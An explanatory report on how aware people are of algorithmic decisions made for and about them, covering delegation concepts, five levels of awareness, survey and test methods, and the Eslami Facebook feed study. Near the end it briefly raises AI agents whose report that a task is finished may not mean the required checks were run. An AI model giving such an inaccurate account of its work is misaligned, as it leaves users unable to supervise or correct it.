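# How Aware People Are of the Algorithmic Decisions Made for Them and About Them

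## What it means to be aware of an algorithmic decision

An algorithmic decision is a choice about a person, or on a person's behalf, that software makes or largely determines. Such decisions include which posts appear in a social media feed, whom an employer interviews, what a driver earns for a trip and whether a bank lends. Algorithm awareness means knowing that such a decision is taking place, as distinct from knowing how the software works. Gagrčin, Naab and Grub (2024) reviewed 169 publications in *Algorithmic media use and algorithm literacy* and found that research on the subject had grown quickly since 2018. For some time, though, researchers had no agreed meaning for "algorithm awareness". *Examining the Impact of Algorithm Awareness on Wikidata's Recommender System Recoin* (2020), a study of a tool that suggests missing entries in an open database, noted that the term's scope was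 still unclear.

Algorithms can make several decisions for and about a job seeker in one weekday. Over breakfast, she opens a social media app, where software has curated her feed by selecting and ordering the posts. Between two of them is an advert for a used car. Software picked her to see it by profiling, which means using data about a person to predict their behaviour, reliability or needs. At eleven, an employer's system ranks the application she sent last week forty-first out of two hundred. In the afternoon, her AI agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages or buying things to complete a task, writes to her landlord to move an appointment.

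She could know most about the message, because she set the task herself and there is probably a copy in her sent folder, though she may never open it. She can see the posts that the software chose for her feed, but not the ones it left out. She can also see the advert, but not who else received it or which facts about her led to her being shown it. She can't see the ranking at all, and if a rejection arrives in a fortnight, it may be worded just as it would be if a recruiter had read every page.

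### Whose decision it was

In at least two of the four cases, software did not decide "on her behalf", though people might say it did in all four. Agency law, which deals with people who act for others, has better terms. A principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. Delegation is handing a decision or task to someone or something else to carry out. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) adds that delegation differs from merely dividing up work because it also transfers authority and responsibility. A third party is an outsider who deals with the agent, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) stresses that agency law concerns this person as well. These terms are borrowed when the agent is a program. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) reports an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents in the common-law sense.

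Software makes some decisions *for the user*. The message to the landlord is the clear case, because the user asked, the agent took on the task, and she is the principal. The feed is less clear. *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 1999) distinguishes strict delegation, which rests on an explicit agreement, from weak delegation, in which one party builds another's independent action into their own plans. Someone who opens a feed to catch up with friends, knowing that software sorts it, delegates in the weak sense. But even weak delegation requires some awareness, because the person delegating must believe that the other party exists and will do the job. A user who has no idea that anything sorts the feed holds no such belief, so by this definition she has delegated nothing, and a company has chosen for her.

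Other decisions, such as those in hiring, credit and welfare, are *about a person, for someone else*. In hiring, the employer is the principal who hands the sorting to software, and the applicant is the third party. She gave the employer a CV and a request, but she could not have handed over the decision to interview her because it was never hers. It doesn't become hers because she stands to benefit. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), on consumer credit, requires lenders to assess creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending, but the lender still decides whether to grant the loan. The car advert mostly belongs in this group too, even if the person who sees it ends up wanting the car.

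Pricing and gig work are *mixed* cases, in which some decisions are made for a person and others about them. A passenger who asks an app to find a car delegates the search, but the fare the app sets is the firm's decision about her. A driver relies on the same app to find customers, while the firm uses it for algorithmic management, which means assigning, pricing, monitoring and disciplining the driver's work. Tomašev and colleagues discuss ride-hailing as delegation from AI to humans, in which the AI delegates work to the driver. In cases like these, it helps to split the transaction into separate decisions and ask who made each one before the software existed. For example, drivers could always look for their own passengers, but they never set the firm's prices.

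The difference between decisions made for people and decisions made about them matters for awareness because people have different claims to information in each case. Under common law, a human agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal, the person they act for, what the principal would want to know. A rejected job applicant has no such claim on the employer's recruiter, let alone on the employer's software, so what she learns depends on other rules, where there are any, or on courtesy.

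### Five levels of awareness

"Knowing about the algorithm" can mean several things, and a person may have some of them and lack others. Dogruel (2021), in *What is Algorithm Literacy?*, distinguishes awareness, meaning that users can tell that a given service uses algorithms and what these do there, from knowledge of the types, functions and scope of algorithms in general. That works well for feeds and search engines. It leaves out the question a refused borrower is likely to ask, which is whether the thing decided *her* case. Five levels cover the ground, here with a refused loan as the example:

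1. **Such systems exist.** The applicant knows that lenders use software to score people who ask for credit.
2. **This service uses one.** She knows that her own bank does.
3. **It acted in my case.** She knows that a score stood behind her refusal.
4. **On what basis.** She knows which facts about her counted, for instance a missed payment or the time she has spent at her address.
5. **With what effect and what recourse.** She knows what the score changed (a flat refusal, say, or a smaller loan) and how to have a person look at it again.

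Someone can reach the second level of awareness and still be wrong at the third. The CFPB, the US federal regulator for consumer finance, covers lenders that combine a scoring system with human judgment in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on refusal notices. At such a lender, a loan officer can refuse an application that passed the scoring system. An applicant who knows that her bank scores everyone might well blame the software for that refusal, which is over-attribution, the mistaken belief that an algorithm made a decision.

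People also do not always reach the levels in order. When a US lender refuses credit or offers it on worse terms, it must send an adverse action notice that states the main reasons or tells the applicant that she may ask for them. The reasons must be the real ones, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can cite "length of residence", for example, without saying that the period was too short. The notice can therefore give her part of level four without level three, since a loan officer could have given the same reason as a scoring model. A separate US law requires the lender to disclose any credit score it used, which tells her that a score was involved but not necessarily how it affected the decision.

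Under the 2023 European directive, a lender that refuses a consumer after an automated assessment must tell her that the assessment was automated (level three), that she has a right to human assessment, and how to contest the decision (level five). The lender has to explain the basis for the decision only if she asks. She can request a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision, and she can also give her own view and ask for a review. The rules took effect on 20 November 2026. Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported two days later that implementation still varied between countries, so a refused borrower's ability to use these rights may depend for now on where she lives.

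### How people find out

People see the outcome of an algorithmic decision but not the alternatives, so they cannot tell from a single outcome why it occurred or whether anything was chosen at all. Ten posts on a screen look the same whether software picked them from three hundred or the user's friends wrote only ten that day. *A Method and Analysis to Elicit User-reported Problems in Intelligent Everyday Applications* (2020) recounts a 2015 study of Facebook in which participants had attributed missing posts to friends hiding them, a reasonable explanation given what they could see.

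*Inspecting or comparing outputs* gets round this by putting a second output next to the first. Two friends hold their phones side by side, or a shopper runs one search in two search engines. People can also compare what they see now with their own past behaviour. A man of 70 whom Dogruel's team interviewed had noticed that when he took an interest in a Spanish red wine, an advert for it often turned up a day later. Had he not remembered the earlier interest, he would have had no reason to connect the advert with it. Content creators whose income depends on being seen go further, and Gagrčin and colleagues describe how they test variants of a post against each other and watch the numbers. Such comparisons are good for establishing that selection happens but rather poor at establishing its basis, since two feeds can differ for many reasons. A job applicant can hardly use this method, because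 she receives only one letter and cannot see the other candidates' files.

*Being notified* spares a person from having to work out that a decision was made. Examples include a refusal notice and an approval prompt, the request that an AI agent shows its user before taking an action. A notice can take a person straight to level three in her own case, and a good one also covers levels four and five. But somebody has to be willing or obliged to send it, and the recipient has to read it. Notices can also give little information. The same European Union directive requires lenders to tell consumers when an offer is personalised through automated processing, but the article does not require them to show what they would have offered someone else.

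People also learn about algorithmic decisions by *hearing from others*, including friends, online groups, news reports, company blogs and teachers. These sources mostly provide the first two levels of awareness. Someone who reads in a newspaper that a welfare office uses a fraud model still doesn't know whether the model flagged her. Word of mouth is more specific when it concerns a decision about someone she knows. *The Public Algorithms Survey in Allegheny County* (2023) reports that residents around Pittsburgh had learned of public-sector algorithms partly through decisions that affected them or their friends and relatives. What people hear can also be unreliable. Gagrčin and colleagues note a genre of advice from people who claim expertise in algorithms, and users' own informal explanations, which researchers call folk theories, can rest on limited or misleading knowledge.

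*Noticing a failure* may be the most natural route to awareness. The reviewed studies suggest that in everyday use, people think about algorithms mainly when a recommendation goes wrong. An uncanny success can have the same effect because it also breaks an expectation. The researcher Taina Bucher catalogued situations in which Facebook users became aware of the algorithm, including when they felt it had profiled or "found" them. But a bad decision may not look like a failure. If a scoring model refuses a borrower with a modest income because of a mistaken record, she may find the refusal believable and so have no reason to look further.

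### What a principal needs to know

A user who starts an AI agent knows that software is acting for her, but she may not know what she has delegated to it. *Governing AI Agents* describes how the principal, here the user, knows too little beforehand about what the agent can do and too little afterwards about what it did.

Some of that ignorance is what people want when they delegate. Falcone and Castelfranchi call it open delegation when the principal names a result and leaves the means to the agent, often because the agent will have fresher or more local information. The law governing human agents fills gaps in instructions with implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains as authority to do what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. "Move my appointment" surely covers writing to the landlord, but it is less clear whether it covers accepting a Saturday or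 explaining that she has a job interview. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes delegation as the transfer of a "bounded capacity to perceive, decide and act", but a one-line instruction to an assistant leaves most of the bounds unstated.

It also matters when people learn of a decision. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible and sending one as irreversible. A user can find out about a draft an hour after it is written, but needs to know about an email before it is sent. *Governing AI Agents* quotes a related point that Norbert Wiener made in 1960, that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be sure the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

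A well-meaning agent may not remove the problem. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) defined an AI system as intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants. He meant this as a statement about motives, not knowledge or ability, and he gave the same account in an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021). In his example, an assistant buys apples for someone who prefers oranges. The assistant is aligned because it was trying to please, even though it bought the wrong fruit. An aligned system would also try to judge when a question is worth interrupting someone for, and it could misjudge that too.

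So the principal has to be able to catch an agent's mistakes even when the agent means well. Unless she knows what she delegated and what the agent did with it, she cannot catch those mistakes, correct a wrong guess, narrow the agent's authority or take it back. The gradual disempowerment argument raises the same concern about whole societies, where people could lose influence little by little as they hand more decisions to AI.

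## How awareness is measured, and how the method changes the answer

The number of people found to have reached each of the five levels depends on how researchers measure awareness. To study the job seeker and her feed, a researcher can ask how aware of algorithms she feels, ask whether she agrees that software picks her posts, give her a quiz, let her describe the app in her own words, or record what she clicks. She could easily seem aware by two of these measures and unaware by the others. In *What do we know about algorithmic literacy?*, Oeldorf-Hirsch and Neubaum (2025) attribute the variety of measures partly to the opacity of algorithms. Researchers can't easily grade an answer when only the company knows the correct one. Of the publications that Gagrčin and colleagues reviewed, 102 examined how users think about algorithms, and only 15 compared users' beliefs with a factual benchmark.

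### Self-rating

The simplest method is to ask people how much they know. A Norwegian survey asked people to rate their own awareness of algorithms, and a British one named uses of AI and asked whether people had heard of them. Longer questionnaires also rely on what people report about themselves. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, gave teachers in Taiwan 15 statements to rate from 1 to 5, including "I can distinguish between AI and non-AI devices". A high rating shows that a teacher feels confident, but she may be unable to tell the devices apart. *Survey Questionnaires and the Measurement of Algorithmic Awareness in Social Research* lists overconfidence and the wish to make a good impression among the weaknesses of such questions.

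The same teachers also answered 25 multiple-choice questions. One asked which of four tasks calls for a high "temperature", the chatbot setting that makes output more varied (the right answer was brainstorming new character designs for a game). The teachers' self-ratings were only weakly related to their test scores, even though both halves of the survey covered concepts, use, evaluation and ethics. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) lists twelve correlations between parts of the two measures for the 288 teachers who completed both. They range from .07 to .24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Some teachers overrated themselves and others underrated themselves. One group with no earlier training in AI scored low on both measures, so people who know little about AI don't always rate themselves highly.

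Verí also pooled three other studies and found a correlation of .055, with a 95% confidence interval from −.047 to .156, which includes zero. This figure calls for caution because all three studies came from one research programme and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire, and the largest, with 2,131 adults, reports a correlation and a p-value that are inconsistent with each other. The studies also concern AI literacy in general, not awareness of algorithmic decisions. Still, the Taiwanese study, by a different team using a different questionnaire, supports the same conclusion.

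The gap probably has several causes. People who don't know what a subject covers can't judge how much of it they lack. Respondents also compare themselves with different people, so a teacher who compares herself with her pupils may feel more skilled than one who compares herself with her programmer spouse. Some self-rating statements describe attitudes, such as "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology", which a test of facts can't confirm. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) uses an older term, the "feeling of knowing", for what self-ratings measure.

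Self-reports seem to be more accurate when they ask about something concrete. Qian, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Building Resilience to Misinformation*, cite research from 2012 in which people who said they knew more internet terms were also better at finding information. Similarly, in the US quiz on AI that Kennedy, Tyson and Saks (2023) describe in *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities*, respondents who said they had heard a lot about AI averaged 4.7 right answers out of six, compared with 1.4 for those who said they had heard nothing. Perhaps people find it easier to remember whether they have come across something than to judge how well they understand it. Broad self-ratings are still popular, however. *AI and algorithmic literacy among health workers* found that they were the most common kind of measure in studies of health workers.

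### Agreement scales

An agreement scale replaces the general question with a set of specific statements. The best-known example for algorithms is the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness scale, or AMCA scale, which Zarouali, Boerman and de Vreese introduced in *Is this recommended by an algorithm?* (2021). It has 13 items in four dimensions, and the researcher fills in the name of a platform and the type of content. For YouTube, the items would include these:

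- *Content filtering* (four items): algorithms show other people different videos from the ones I see.
- *Automated decision-making* (three items): algorithms need no human judgment to decide which videos to show me.
- *Human-algorithm interplay* (three items): the videos that algorithms recommend depend on data about my online behaviour.
- *Ethical considerations* (three items): those recommendations can reflect human prejudices and stereotypes.

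The developers tested the scale for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of the Turkish Version of the Algorithmic Media Content Awareness*, report high original reliabilities of .89 to .92, meaning that people who endorsed one item in a dimension tended to endorse the others. In their own sample of 414 students at one Turkish university, the reliabilities ranged from .74 to .81. Karakoç Keskin and Demirel (2025), in *Algoritmik Medya İçeriği Farkındalık Ölçeğinin (AMCA-scale) Türkçe Uyarlaması*, made a second Turkish version and tested it on 386 users of Instagram, Netflix and YouTube, recruited through snowball sampling, in which participants recruit others. Neither sample supports strong conclusions about Turkey as a whole. More importantly, high reliability does not show that the answers are accurate, because a respondent who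 agrees with every item is also perfectly consistent.

Agreement with any of the 13 items on this scale counts as awareness, so someone who agrees with everything gets the top score. The scale can show which claims about a platform people accept more readily than others, but it can't distinguish people who know the claims are true from people who tend to agree with whatever they are asked.

Naming the algorithm in a survey question also tells respondents that it exists. Suppose a user has never suspected that anything sorts her feed. She reads in the first item that algorithms recommend content to her, and by the fourth she has read that other people see different content. Both claims sound plausible, so she agrees. Her score then measures how believable she finds the claims, although the researcher wanted to know whether she was already aware of them. The same would happen if an interviewer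 asked a refused borrower, "Did you know that the bank used a scoring model?" She might say yes to avoid looking naive. Even if she says no, she knows now, and the interviewer can no longer use later questions about the refusal to find out what she would have said unprompted.

The two Turkish teams also disagree about the answer options. Yasan Ak and Kamalı Arslantaş describe a scale from "not at all aware" to "completely aware", whereas Karakoç Keskin and Demirel used "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and say this follows the original. On the agreement scale, a user who thinks people pick her films can reject the claim that software does, but on the awareness scale she would have to call herself unaware of something she believes is false.

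### Scored knowledge tests

People can't score well on a test with right and wrong answers just by agreeing with every statement. Gagrčin and colleagues point to one such test, a scale that Leyla Dogruel and co-workers validated in 2022. It builds on the distinction between awareness and knowledge that Dogruel set out in 2021. The team started with 46 questions, 20 on awareness and 26 on knowledge. The awareness questions covered what algorithms do and which products rely on them, with decoys such as printed magazines among the products. The knowledge questions included true-or-false statements about how algorithms work.

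In July 2019, 331 German internet users answered the full set, and the team cut it to 32 questions. In October, 1,041 others answered those, this time with an "I don't know" option on every question. The final version has 11 awareness and 11 knowledge items. The team dropped some questions because they were too easy. In the first group, 97% knew that algorithms don't use "our dreams" as data, so that question barely distinguished people who knew more from those who knew less. The team also dropped the false statement that there is always an indication when an algorithm is at work. Most people recognized it as false, which suggests that they don't count on being notified.

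The team chose its questions with item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. The two-parameter model gives the probability that person *j* answers item *i* correctly:

**P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aᵢ(θⱼ − bᵢ)))**

Here θⱼ (theta) is the person's level of awareness, usually on a scale where the average person scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The item's difficulty, bᵢ, is the level of awareness at which a person has an even chance of getting it right. Its discrimination, aᵢ, is how steeply the chances rise around that point, and e is the constant 2.718... If θⱼ equals bᵢ, the exponent is zero and the probability is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%.

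Kennedy and colleagues fitted this model to the Pew quiz. The question about music playlists has a difficulty of −0.19 and a discrimination of 3.48, so a person of average awareness has about a 66% chance of answering it correctly. The chance is about 6% for someone one standard deviation below average and 98% for someone one standard deviation above. The question about spam filters has a difficulty of −0.02 and a discrimination of 2.14, and the corresponding chances are 51%, 11% and 90%. The playlist question therefore distinguishes more sharply between people near the average.

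Dogruel's team used the Rasch model, a stricter model which assumes that every item is equally good at distinguishing people who score high from people who score low. This lets researchers rank people by counting their right answers, and lets later researchers swap in new items as services change. The 1,041 respondents averaged 6.2 out of 11 on awareness and 5.1 on knowledge.

The team then checked the scores against three scenarios. People had to click on the pictures that showed an algorithm at work, guess which video YouTube would play next, and advise a man who kept seeing adverts for trekking gear after buying a backpack. Good advice included deleting cookies but not restarting the computer. Higher scorers generally did better in all three. This is decent evidence that the test measures something useful, although choosing good advice in a survey is easier than remembering to follow it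 at home.

Newer tests cover AI more broadly. Verí describes a 12-item test of AI literacy, published in 2026, on which the median German-speaking adult gets 8 right. Scores on the 51-item test it derives from largely agreed with those on another scored test (a correlation of .58) but were almost unrelated to self-ratings (.04). Scores on a third test, of literacy in generative AI, predicted students' performance on tasks with an AI tool better than their self-rated skill with ChatGPT did.

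### Recognition quizzes and lucky guesses

In a recognition quiz, people pick out the algorithm from a short list. Pew Research Center's *Test your awareness of artificial intelligence in everyday life* has six questions and is open to anyone. One question is "When using email, which of the following uses artificial intelligence (AI)?" The options are marking a message as read, scheduling a message, sorting messages by date and filing a message as spam, plus "Not sure". Pew gave the quiz to 11,004 US adults between 12 and 18 December 2022. They averaged 3.7 right answers, and 30% got all six. The 2026 test that Verí describes is a more recent benchmark for adults, but its questions are different, so the two results can't show a trend.

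The quiz is good at identifying people who know little. All six questions are fairly easy, and Kennedy and colleagues note that it provides comparatively little information about people with high awareness. It also depends on Pew's definition of AI, which excludes some tasks that require an algorithm, such as sorting email by date. Before the quiz, respondents read that AI is designed to learn tasks that humans typically do, which defined the term but also gave them a hint.

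The Pew survey also shows how two methods can give different results within one questionnaire. Before taking the quiz, respondents estimated how often they interacted with AI, and 44% said less than several times a week. The figure was 63% among those who scored two or fewer on the quiz and 25% among those who got everything right. High scorers may use more AI, but someone who doesn't realise that a spam filter is AI won't count it, so a low estimate can also reflect low awareness.

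Any multiple-choice score includes some luck. Suppose a question has three options and 45% of people answer it correctly. If everyone who doesn't know guesses at random, a third of them will hit the right answer. Let *k* be the share who really know:

**0.45 = k + (1 − k)/3**

Solving for *k* gives (0.45 − 0.333)/0.667, or 17.5%. In a group of 1,000, 175 people know the answer and 825 guess. Of those who guess, 275 are correct, bringing the total to 450 right answers. Reporting that "almost half" know the answer would overstate knowledge more than twofold. The problem is worse for true-or-false items, where guessing alone would score 50%. Qian and colleagues tried out 20 questions on digital knowledge, mostly drafted with ChatGPT in a true-or-false format, and on average 87% of people answered each correctly. If every question was true-or-false and those who didn't know guessed, about 74%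 knew the answer on average.

A "Not sure" option reduces guessing, so any correction for guessing has to be based on the wrong answers. On Pew's spam question, 51% were right, 22% chose one of the three wrong options and 27% were unsure. If the people who answered wrongly were guessing at random, about a third as many, or 7%, would have guessed right, leaving 44% who knew. But the wrong answers don't look random, because 13% chose scheduling a message while 4% and 5% chose the other two options. Quite a few people probably believed that scheduling uses AI, and no correction for guessing accounts for mistaken beliefs.

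Willingness to guess also varies between people. Women in the Pew survey chose "Not sure" more often than men on every question, and a smaller share of them got all six right (23%, compared with 38% of men). Part of that gap may come from women being less willing to guess.

### Open interviews

Interviewers can avoid giving the answer away by not mentioning algorithms. *Black box measures?* (Hargittai, Gruber and colleagues, 2020) sets out a way to study people's algorithm skills when even the researchers lack the "ground truth" because companies keep the details secret. *Algorithm Awareness as an Important Internet Skill* (Gruber, Hargittai and colleagues, 2021) uses the same interviews to examine voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. The researchers talked to 83 people in the United States, Germany, Bosnia, Hungary and Serbia in the summer of 2019. They recruited people for a study of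 adults' internet experience and didn't reveal the real topic beforehand. They asked people to explain "how you think the process works when you ask the voice assistant a question", rather than asking about algorithms, and then asked how the assistant came up with its responses.

Only a few participants used the terms "algorithm" or "artificial intelligence", yet many described some kind of automatic decision-making. Asking them to define "algorithm" in a survey would have missed this. Experience was a poor guide to awareness. A 41-year-old Hungarian woman who neither owned nor used a voice assistant described one in detail, comparing its answers with a Google search and explaining that it collects data for targeted advertising. People often drew on what they knew from other services or had heard from friends and the media.

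Interviews also have limitations. The 83 participants came from the researchers' personal networks and further referrals, and just over half had a college degree, so the results can't be used to estimate what percentage of the public is aware. People may also know something and not mention it. Some of the questions weren't neutral. Asking "what does your voice assistant know about you?" implies that it knows something. Three researchers coded each interview separately and then discussed their differences, which helps reduce inconsistent coding but can't establish how the assistant worked.

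Some researchers prompt participants on purpose. *Sensitizing for Algorithms* (2024) recommends preparatory interviews, diaries and questionnaires that get people thinking about algorithmic systems before the main study. This makes conversations richer, but researchers who want to measure what participants knew at the start have to do so before the preparation. A gentler option is to set the question in a story about someone else, as the "Sarah's story" question for social media users does.

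### Behavioural tasks and usage logs

Observing people's behavior avoids relying on their opinion of themselves. In a 2026 experiment, *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, participants made quick choices between options, some of which carried a recommendation label. Their self-rated awareness of algorithmic influence barely correlated with how often they followed the labels (−.04), and the quarter who rated themselves most aware behaved just like those who rated themselves least aware.

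Those participants may have judged their own awareness correctly. A person can know that software made a recommendation and follow it anyway, because she is in a hurry or because its recommendations are usually good. Behaviour depends on motive, time and skill as well as awareness, so a task that measures resistance will miss people who are aware of a recommendation and content to follow it.

The same problem is even clearer in usage logs. A log can record that someone deleted her cookies, but she may have done it to fix a broken page. Searching for other products, one of the remedies in the trekking-gear scenario, looks the same as ordinary shopping. It can also be unclear whose behaviour a log shows. Gruber and colleagues interviewed a 68-year-old American woman who lived with an Alexa device that her husband had bought and used. She refused to speak to it because she didn't trust it, so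 the household's log would show no sign of her wariness.

A platform's logs can show what its software did, for example that a ranking system moved a particular post down on a particular day. Researchers can compare that record with the user's own account to check whether the account is accurate.

### Counting the decisions that no algorithm made

Most of these instruments look for one kind of mistake, which is failing to notice a real algorithm. A full measure also has to count over-attribution:

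| | She believes an algorithm decided | She believes no algorithm decided |
|---|---|---|
| **An algorithm decided** | Correct awareness | Unawareness |
| **No algorithm decided** | Over-attribution | Correctly ruled out |

Suppose an employer rejects 100 applicants, 60 through software and 40 after a recruiter has read the file. If all 100 blame the software, a survey of only the 60 would find 100% awareness, even though they would have blamed the software either way. The survey would also leave out the 40 who are wrong. Suppose instead that 45 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 blame the software. Awareness falls to 75%, but the applicants are much better at telling software decisions from human ones. Subtracting the rate of over-attribution (the share of the 40 who wrongly blame the software) from the rate of correct awareness shows the improvement. The score is 100 − 100 = 0 in the first case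 and 75 − 25 = 50 in the second.

The AMCA scale contains no false claims to reject, so it cannot identify people who see algorithms where there are none. Pew's quiz can identify some of them. Depending on the question, between 10% and 22% of respondents picked a wrong option, and 9% thought that connecting to a wireless speaker by Bluetooth uses AI. But each question allowed only one choice, so someone who believes that everything with a screen uses AI would probably still pick the chatbot as the most likely answer, and Pew would count her as aware.

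The Dogruel scale does better because it scores decoys separately, but this works only if the decoys really don't involve algorithms. In the picture scenario, people who scored higher were slightly more likely to click on a remote control, which was marked as an error. They may have been thinking of smart TVs, which do recommend programmes. If so, the scoring counted them as seeing an algorithm where there was none, although they had noticed a real one.

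### How far up the five levels each method reaches

Few of the instruments get as far as level three, where a person knows that an algorithm acted in her own case.

| Instrument | Levels it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | 1 and 2, on the person's own word | Measures confidence |
| AMCA scale | 2, and in general terms 4 | Teaches the answer and rewards agreement |
| Dogruel scale | 1, and in general terms 4; one scenario touches on 5 | Items age as products change |
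| Pew quiz | 1 | Lucky guesses; one choice per question |
| Open interviews | 1, 2 and general ideas about 4; 3 if there are records to check | Small samples, and often no known right answer |
| Behavioural tasks and logs | Actions that may reflect 2 or 5; 3 if joined to the person's own account | Can't show what the person believed |

The AMCA scale's items say "me" and "my", but they ask how a platform treats the respondent in general, so the scale does not reach level three. A user can correctly agree that algorithms personalise her videos without knowing whether an algorithm hid her sister's post on Tuesday.

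A test of level three needs a particular decision, a record of who or what made it, and a question that doesn't reveal what the record shows. A researcher could take 200 rejected applications from an employer's files, half of them rejected by software and half by recruiters, and ask each applicant how they think the employer reached its decision. The answers would fill all four cells of the table. The obstacle is that the employer has to open its files and may have little to gain from the result.

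For AI agents, the records may be easier to get, because the user or her employer can often see a history of what the agent did. But among the 24 publications in his review, Verí found no validated test of whether an individual can supervise an agent across the whole job, from limiting its permissions to recovering from its errors and checking its work. A user who gets full marks on a quiz about language models could still make a mistake he describes, which is to take an agent's report that it has finished as proof that it ran the required checks.

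## How social media users discover that their feeds are filtered

Software makes many choices to produce a social media feed, even though the result looks like a plain list of posts. It first gathers candidate posts. In Facebook's early years, these came from a user's friends and the pages she followed. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Instagram and TikTok now recommend content from anywhere on the platform. The software then uses her past behaviour to predict how she will respond to each post, and sorts the posts by those predictions. Facebook's *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019) lists some of the signals the company may use for Pages and groups: how long someone has followed or belonged to one, how often they engage with it and how often it posts.

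In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user has 300 posts that could appear in her feed, and the software counts a predicted like as one point and a predicted comment as five. Her cousin's holiday photo has a 25% chance of a like from her and almost no chance of a comment, so it scores 0.25. A neighbour's complaint about parking has a 10% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment, so it scores 0.10 + (5 × 0.04) = 0.30 and ranks above the photo. If the photo is in 60th place and she stops after 40 posts, she never sees it and has no sign that it exists, even though the software neither deleted nor blocked it.

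### The question about Sarah's post

The best-known study of whether users know that their feeds are filtered is *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, by Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015). They recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, with quotas that roughly matched the US population on gender, age, race and socioeconomic status. Twenty-one studied or worked at the University of Illinois, and the rest included servers, delivery workers, homemakers and performers. All but one of the 40 used Facebook at least once a day.

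The interviewers first asked each participant, without mentioning an algorithm, to imagine that a friend, Sarah, had shared a story with all her friends, and to say whether it would appear in the participant's feed. They also asked whether participants had missed stories they would have liked to see, and why. Twenty-five people (62.5%) thought that everything their friends posted reached their feed, and that if they missed something, they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely. The other 15 said that Facebook might have filtered the story out.

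The 40 participants were not a random sample of Facebook users. If they had been, 25 out of 40 would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 76%, so the real uncertainty is larger than that. Matias (2014), in *A Social Science Audit for Facebook's News Feed?*, an account of a talk by members of the team, describes the 62.5% as "not aware or uncertain", which is looser than the paper's wording. He dates the fieldwork to April to November 2013. The result is good evidence that daily users could miss the filter completely, but it doesn't show how many users miss it today.

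### What people made of the missing posts

After the opening questions, the researchers showed participants FeedVis, an application they had built. It displayed the stories that the participant's friends had posted over a period of up to a week in one column, and only those that Facebook had put in the participant's feed in another. A second view grouped friends by the share of their stories that had appeared in the feed: "rarely shown" (0–10%), "sometimes shown" (45–55%) and "mostly shown" (90–100%). Matias notes that the first column left out posts that Facebook's spam filter had caught or that users had reported.

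Fifteen of the participants who hadn't known that their feeds were filtered were very surprised by how long the column of unfiltered posts was. Eleven discovered that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven of them had assumed that these friends didn't post, and a few people thought that a friend had left Facebook. Others had drawn conclusions about the friendship itself. The participant whose remark gave the paper its title had never seen a certain friend post anything and had concluded that they weren't close. Eslami and colleagues speculate that whenever a Facebook developer adjusts a parameter, someone may wrongly start to feel unloved.

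Nineteen participants, including some who already knew about the filter, were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the stories they had missed, especially those from family. But more than half (21) came to appreciate the algorithm during the session. Many of the hidden stories were likes, birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that had nothing to do with the participant. When the researchers let them rearrange the results, participants disagreed with Facebook more about friends than about individual stories, moving 43% of their friends to a different category but only 17% of the stories.

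Thirty of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email, which the paper says went out two to six months later. Twenty-one said they had begun trying to influence what they saw, for instance by switching to the "Most Recent" setting or being choosier about what they liked. One had stopped using Facebook because she felt lied to. Twenty-four were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, and six were less satisfied. The paper states that 83% of those who replied had changed their behaviour, but elsewhere it counts nine people who reported no change, which would make it 70%. These results are self-reported, and the study had no control group.

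### How the aware participants had found out

Only three of the 15 aware participants had learned of the algorithm from other people or the news. Twelve had noticed that some friends turned up in their feeds far more often than others. One had about 900 friends and felt that she or he saw only 30 of them. Seven had reasoned from the amount of material: with so many friends posting, something had to be choosing. (Some people gave more than one explanation.)

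Participants who used Facebook actively were more likely to know that their feeds were filtered. Years of membership, number of friends, and the share of friends' stories that Facebook showed made no noticeable difference. Aware participants visited Facebook 27 times a day on average, compared with 7 for the unaware, although a few very heavy users raised the first figure. All 15 aware participants posted stories of their own, whereas the unaware group included people who only read. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were aware, compared with eight of the other 33. Facebook showed page managers how many people each post had reached. They saw that some posts reached far more people than others and inferred that the same was true of their personal posts.

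The paper reports its largest test statistic for adjusting the feed through settings, but it seems to have swapped two rows, since its own counts produce that statistic for page management. Adjusting the feed was a weaker clue, because although all 15 aware participants had done it, so had 19 of the 25 unaware ones. Those 19 had used the controls without concluding that anything was filtering their posts.

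The direction of cause is uncertain too. Managing a page probably does reveal the filter, but someone who already suspects a filter has more reason to open the settings and experiment. With only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a modest effect of long membership. It does show that someone could see an algorithm's output every day for years without realising that there was an algorithm. Matias reports that even graduate students in the team's pilot tests hadn't realised that they weren't seeing everything.

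### Awareness since 2013

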